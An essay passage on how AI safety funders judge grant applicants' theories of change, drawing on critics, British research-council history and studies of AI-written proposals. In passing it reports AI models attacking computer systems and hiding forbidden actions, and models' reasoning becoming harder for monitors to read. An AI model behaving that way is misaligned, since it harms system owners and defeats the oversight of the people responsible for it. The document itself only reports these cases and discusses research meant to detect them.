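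A team can reasonably pursue several routes to impact, but having several doesn't tell it whether it is making progress on any of them. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The team now chooses problems that stand directly in the way of safe AI and that it is well placed to solve. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recommended measuring progress on tasks that stand in for concrete safety goals, and pointed to work at Anthropic in which a simple way of steering a model had beaten more complex methods.

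Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim used to be a full understanding of how neural networks work, but it now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons would do well in a grant application because they identify a present need and the people who have it. Anthropic's models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company's investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

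Lindsey's other reason bears on Segerie's 2023 argument that interpretability wasn't urgent because advanced models would keep reasoning in written English, which people could read. Segerie put the chance of something like this at about 60%. Lindsey reports that by late 2026, Anthropic had found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither finding shows that written reasoning has become useless. But because Segerie stated his assumption and gave it a probability, readers can see that this part of his case has weakened. His complaint that the field lacked direct uses looks stronger now that two leading teams have gone looking for them.

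Some researchers think the older aim is more achievable than these teams came to believe. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks tangle unrelated concepts together. In an early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense to the people studying them. After ordinary design improvements, with the same model size and training data, between 99% and 100% of them did. If Cammarata is right, a project to understand a whole network is more likely to produce its output. A funder would still need to ask who would use that understanding and whether they could act on it in time.

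## Objections to the requirement and the funders' replies

The main critics of the requirement agree that funders should care what a project leads to. They object to what happens when funders ask applicants about this on a form and money depends on the answer.

### Pressure to exaggerate

Elizabeth Van Nostrand's complaint in *Grant applications and grand narratives* grew out of her plan to test vegans in the effective altruism movement for nutritional problems. She thought this was a good project, and more likely to be useful than vague research on alignment strategy. But when she had to state its impact "on the world", it felt "small and sad". She was tempted to make things up. She wouldn't lie, but her real beliefs seemed too modest to submit, so she was then tempted to give up on the application.

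Van Nostrand thinks asking for a theory of change drives away people who value the work for its own sake. Several people urged a friend of hers, who liked organising community events, to apply for funding. The friend struggled to do so because it felt wrong to justify the events as protection against catastrophe. Van Nostrand argues that when such people don't run events, the events may be worse, because the organiser may care less about the participants, and the job may fall to one of the few capable people whose main concern is catastrophic risk.

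Applicants who feel no duty to be truthful have an advantage, since they can write whatever a grantmaker hopes to read. Underconfident people do badly, and while grantmakers can discount inflated claims, they can't correct for the underconfidence of people who never apply. Funders try to reach these people by urging everyone to apply, but this takes up the time of evaluators and of applicants whose projects have no chance.

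Even an honest applicant can drift into proposing work they don't want to do. When Van Nostrand asked Lightspeed Grants to fund a literature review on stimulants, she found herself adding a protocol for people to test medication on themselves. She would have liked someone to write the protocol but didn't want to do it herself, and she removed it before submitting. She blames the addition mostly on the form's questions about expansion.

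A grantmaker who had worked on the Long-Term Future Fund's form replied, in a personal capacity, that most applicants take the question to mean something like "what are the expected consequences of your project?" The grantmaker added that their answers didn't generally sound grandiose and that nobody seemed to have complained before. This is fair evidence about the people who applied, but little evidence about those the question put off, because a grantmaker never reads their answers. The grantmaker considered the risk of putting people off one of the critic's most worrying points, but doubted that an open fund could do much about it. Narrow calls for proposals and direct approaches seemed more likely to reach such people.

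One commenter, whose career was mostly funded by US government grants, thought that not asking was worse. Those grants required no explicit reasoning about results, the commenter wrote, so applicants competed on how well they knew the agency and its likely reviewers. Van Nostrand argues that asking the question also favors insiders. Her whole theory of change for one project was that it would improve the effective altruism movement's "epistemics", meaning how well its members reason, and that answer worked. But she dared to stop there only because she knew how the judges thought and Lightspeed had promised to ask follow-up questions. Insiders seem to do well under both systems, though a direct question at least gives outsiders a chance to make their case.

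### Van Nostrand's remedies

The most promising of her suggestions is to ask for outcomes at several percentiles. The two researchers with the test for hidden abilities might answer like this:

| Percentile | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 5th | The test fails, and the researchers publish a short account of why |
| 50th | The test works on small models, but no company uses it |
| 99th | A company uses the test, finds a concealed skill and delays a release |
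| 99.9th | Several governments require companies to run the test |

The researchers can now describe the hope that justifies the grant without implying that it is likely. A funder can also check the medians, but only across many grants, because half of all projects should fall short of theirs. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out 141 grants in the 11 months to March 2024. If all those applicants had given honest and accurate medians, about 70 projects would have reached theirs. If only 20 had, the fund would have known that its applicants were too hopeful. The most extreme outcomes are much harder to check. At that rate, the fund would see a 99.9th-percentile result about once every six and a half years, so a dishonest applicant could write almost anything in the last row.

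Van Nostrand also wants funders to publish a list of intermediate goals that applicants may treat as ends in themselves, such as making safety researchers more productive. Applicants would still have to explain how their project leads to the goal, but not why the goal matters. She would leave out "increase awareness" and "grow the movement", because growth is useful only if somebody knows what the new people should do. She accepts that some applicants would meet the wording of a goal without serving its purpose.

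She also proposes letting the reluctant organiser name a respected person who wants the events to happen, and having that person explain why they matter. This would probably have helped her friend. But it would most help applicants who already know someone grantmakers respect, so it would add to the insiders' advantage that she dislikes.

Her idea of comparing projects avoids that problem. She finds it hard to say how much a project lowers the chance of catastrophe, but often easy to say that it is twice as valuable as one the funder has already supported. Funders would have to publish rated examples, and she suggests inventing the low-rated ones to spare real grantees.

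### Results that nobody planned

Van Nostrand's nutrition project changed people's behavior, though not quite as she had planned. She later said that many prominent effective altruists had sought out tests and changed their supplements, mainly because of a post she wrote about iron. She hadn't known at the start that iron would be the main problem. Even if she had, she would have felt uncomfortable offering "impact by motivating others" as a plan.

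A former grantmaker at Arnold Ventures, a $2 billion American philanthropy, objected more broadly that the greatest benefits sometimes come from people who had no idea where their work would lead, and gave penicillin as an example. This grantmaker chose problems worth addressing, found talented people who were already working on them and mainly lacked money, and funded them. With this method, the funder still decides which problems matter but doesn't ask anyone to predict the steps by which the work will lead to benefits.

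The economists Azoulay and Li give two more examples, the cancer drug Gleevec and RSA encryption. Public grants for general research in genetics and theoretical computer science contributed to both. Such cases show that unplanned benefits can be enormous, but not how often such benefits occur, because open-ended grants that led nowhere are rarely written about.

*Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) compares the topics of ordinary grants with those of the papers they produced. The researchers took about 91,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which labels each grant by disease and research area. They trained a program on those labels and used it to label the resulting papers, which gave them about 1.25 million pairs of a grant and a paper. In 70% of pairs, the paper had at least one label that the grant lacked, or 58% after the researchers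 merged similar labels. Only 13% of papers had no label in common with their grant.

The labels describe subjects, so they don't show whether an unexpected result was useful or whether it surprised the investigators. The comparison with AI safety is also imperfect. A medical funder still benefits if a cancer grant produces a discovery about diabetes, but an AI safety funder may have paid for harm if its grant produces a way to make models more powerful. An AI safety funder therefore has more reason than the NIH to ask where a project is likely to go, even if the answer will sometimes be wrong.

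The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* suggests an experiment that would provide better evidence. Funders would support some projects in the usual way and encourage other researchers to follow their findings wherever they led, then compare the results.

### Britain's "Pathways to Impact"

Britain's research councils asked applicants a similar question for about a decade. They introduced "Pathways to Impact" in 2009, according to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*. Applicants attached two pages on how they would reach people outside universities and a summary of up to 4,000 characters on who would benefit and how.

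In *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (2016), Chubb and Watermeyer studied the views of 50 academics in Britain and Australia on statements of expected research impact. Many described exaggeration as a normal part of getting money. *Impact sensationalism* (2016), their summary of the work, quotes a British professor: "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies." Others thought it unscientific to predict impact before doing the research. An Australian lecturer was more relaxed, and distinguished lying from telling an imaginative story about how the work might fit into a bigger picture.

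Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, replied that a small number of proposals had gone too far but most were accurate, and that expert reviewers could tell what was plausible. His claim about reviewers is hard to test, because a reviewer who believes a skilful exaggeration doesn't find out. Interviews with fifty people also can't establish how common exaggeration was, or whether it won anyone a grant. The British councils let applicants explain why their research had no pathway to impact, so the professor officially had an honest option. Academics disagreed about whether the statements affected decisions at all.

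UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that now includes the councils, dropped both documents in March 2020. It had found them of little benefit in funding decisions, according to the University of Westminster's *What we know about changes to Impact in UKRI proposals*. But UKRI kept impact as a criterion. In *UKRI: Impact is core to the research application process*, Anne Sofie Laegran told researchers at Edinburgh that they would now have to fit it into the main case for their research, with no extra pages.

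The old Pathways to Impact statements had at least made some researchers plan. In the University of Oxford's *What do the recent changes to Pathways to Impact mean*, a specialist in public engagement wrote that researchers often left the statement until last, but that it gave them a reason to seek advice. About 15% of researchers in Oxford's mathematical, physical and life sciences departments used it to request money for public engagement.

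The British councils judged research mainly on its excellence and treated impact as secondary. AI safety funders pay for research because of its impact, so UKRI's finding that the statements rarely helped doesn't apply to them. Their applicants are probably still tempted to exaggerate, and the temptation may be stronger when the answer counts for more. But many of these applicants chose the field because they want to lower the risk from AI, so they have less need to invent a connection between their research and its impact than a professor who just wants to do basic science.

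### A rejected applicant asks for scores

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that suspended its work in 2025 after several funders turned it down. He has an obvious grievance and wants funders to move money from research to political advocacy. But he published the rejections, so readers can judge part of his case for themselves.

Open Philanthropy told him that the group's counterfactual impact didn't clear an "especially high bar" for advocacy organisations of its legal type. It also called the group's strengths and weaknesses "an imperfect match for its activities" and said its lobbying record wasn't strong enough. Longview Philanthropy, another funder of AI safety work, wrote that it knew of more promising projects than its donors could pay for. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection.

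Green-Lowe compared Open Philanthropy's email with the six criteria in its governance call. He could loosely match the email's remarks to three of them, and found nothing about strategic judgement, project risks or scale. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than he suggests, because a polite email to an applicant does not record how staff reached the decision. The email's remark about activities also resembles the call's test of whether a theory of change justifies the proposed activities.

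Another objection, that applicants can't tell whether a weak theory of change led to their rejection, is harder to answer. In its call for governance proposals, Coefficient Giving said that staff would judge initial expressions of interest mainly on theory of change, track record and strategic judgement, and that most applicants would get no feedback at that stage. An applicant rejected for a weak theory of change would therefore usually not find out why.

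Green-Lowe wants funders to score applications against written rubrics. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. A rehousing programme could earn up to 3 points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 8 for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Where nobody could count the results, independent judges scored applications against detailed descriptions of what the funder wanted. He would let AI safety funders overrule the total score if they wrote down why.

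One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that applicants would game targets such as the number of meetings with Congress, since advocates could arrange hundreds of pointless ones. Green-Lowe proposed scoring the quality of the meetings as well. He pointed out that restaurants know what is on a food inspector's checklist and mostly pass by keeping their kitchens clean.

A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any well-functioning fund had formal criteria, but Green-Lowe cited published rubrics from several foundations. The manager's better defence was that the fund deliberately chose people with different principles. Nobody knows which grantmaker's view of AI risk is right, and a single rubric could repeat one person's mistake across every application.

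Another of the fund's managers once liked the idea of measuring projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the chance by 0.01 percentage points would count for 100. The manager later decided that correct estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best qualitative judgement. Green-Lowe thinks even a rough figure, with honest error bars, would be more rigorous than none.

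A rubric would make decisions more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. A funder of homelessness services can see whether people have somewhere to live and adjust the points. An AI safety funder has no comparable result for deciding how many points a meeting or a paper deserves. The funder could still score the theory of change itself. Two assessors who disagreed about the value of the engineer's self-copying test could probably agree on whether she had named who would run it and given evidence that they wanted it.

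Green-Lowe would presumably welcome that, since he also wants clearer theories of change. He complains that nobody explains who is supposed to read academic papers on AI governance or why those readers would then act differently. One possible answer is Allan Dafoe's view that most of the value of such research lies in the expertise it builds, but a funder who shares that view would need to write it down.

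Formal procedures can be inconsistent too. Richard Holliman led a review of Pathways to Impact at a British research council that funds physics and astronomy. *Pathways to excellence in public engagement* (Holliman, 2018) reports that the assessment is "inconsistent, unclear and lacks rigour in places". Applicants didn't know what counted as acceptable, and the council rarely checked whether grantees were carrying out their plans. Holliman thought all of these problems could be fixed.

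### When the funder works out the steps

Some of these problems shrink if the funder does more of the reasoning. In its 2025 call for technical research, Coefficient Giving published the two dangers that had shaped its choice of topics: that AI systems with roughly human-level abilities might develop goals that conflict with those of their developers, and that today's safety techniques might fail on systems far more capable than people. Applicants might have to connect their proposals to these concerns, but they didn't have to come up with them, so a researcher who simply found the science interesting could apply without arguing that the work would prevent a catastrophe.

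The drawback is that applicants then depend on the funder's view of the field. Coefficient Giving admitted that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew. It marked eight of the 21 topics as favourites and set a high bar for three. Two of those three were research to clarify the risks from powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Applicants in these two areas would probably find it hardest to say in advance who would use their results.

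However, a chosen topic need not prevent surprises. Aslan and colleagues found that NIH grants from targeted calls were about 4 percentage points more likely than others to produce papers with unexpected labels, after adjusting for other differences between the grants. They don't claim that targeting caused the difference.

Coefficient Giving has moved further towards projects that its own staff devise since it closed its governance call in January 2026. Fellows on its technical team, for example, may assess how important, neglected and tractable a possible project is, interview outside experts, and then try to persuade suitable people to take it on, according to MATS's advertisement *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. The team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025.

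This should suit people like Van Nostrand's friend, who would no longer have to make the case for their own work. It helps someone in Green-Lowe's position less, because an advocate whose approach never occurs to the staff has no decision to dispute, whereas a funder that rejects an application has at least considered it. Staff may also be too generous to a theory of change they wrote themselves, so they need a colleague to argue against it as much as any applicant does.

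### Applications written with AI

Language models have made a persuasive answer much easier to produce. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon found that applications to 12 research funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). The share of applications below the quality threshold fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025. Rees and Wilsdon say they can't yet tell how much of this is due to AI.

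Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* (2026) describes how a researcher had a model write a proposal from the title and aim of one of his failed applications. The first draft needed only about twenty further prompts and little thought from him. It was clear and confident, whereas his original had got bogged down in "what ifs", though a grantmaker assessing a theory of change might have learned more from those.

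Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, obtained confidential proposals, both funded and unfunded, from two American universities and estimated from the wording of each abstract how much of it a language model had written. When they compared proposals by the same researcher, those with heavier AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded at the NIH, but there was no clear difference at the National Science Foundation (NSF). Proposals with more AI involvement were also closer in content to work the same agency had recently funded.

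The NIH projects with more AI involvement went on to produce about 5% more papers, but with no detectable increase in highly cited ones. These findings don't prove that AI caused the differences, because researchers might use AI more when proposing safe, conventional work, which could also be easier to fund.

Funders can't reliably identify applications written with AI. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) counted words and phrases that language models overuse in 221,425 abstracts of funded projects. These words and phrases became 27% to 54% more common at three large public funders after the release of ChatGPT. At two of the three, the rate has since fallen well below its peak, and Naser can't tell whether researchers are using AI less, newer models write differently, or people have learned to remove the telltale words. In July 2025 the NIH announced that applications substantially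 developed by AI would become ineligible for funding. Rees and Wilsdon call this kind of ban "impossible to enforce".

Some critics of the requirement advise funders to give less weight to written proposals and more to researchers' records and previous work. AI safety funders already rely heavily on both, but going further would hurt newcomers, who have little to show besides a proposal. It would also not help a capable outsider with an idea that no grantmaker has thought of.

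A fluent theory of change is now poor evidence that the applicant can reason well, because a language model could have written it. A grantmaker can still check whether the steps are right, whoever wrote them. In its 2025 call for technical proposals, Coefficient Giving expected to decide on small grants after a written proposal and a short video meeting. In such a meeting, a grantmaker could ask the engineer which step she trusts least and what she would do if it failed. A model could also have invented her sentence about security staff at two companies, but a grantmaker can phone the companies to check.
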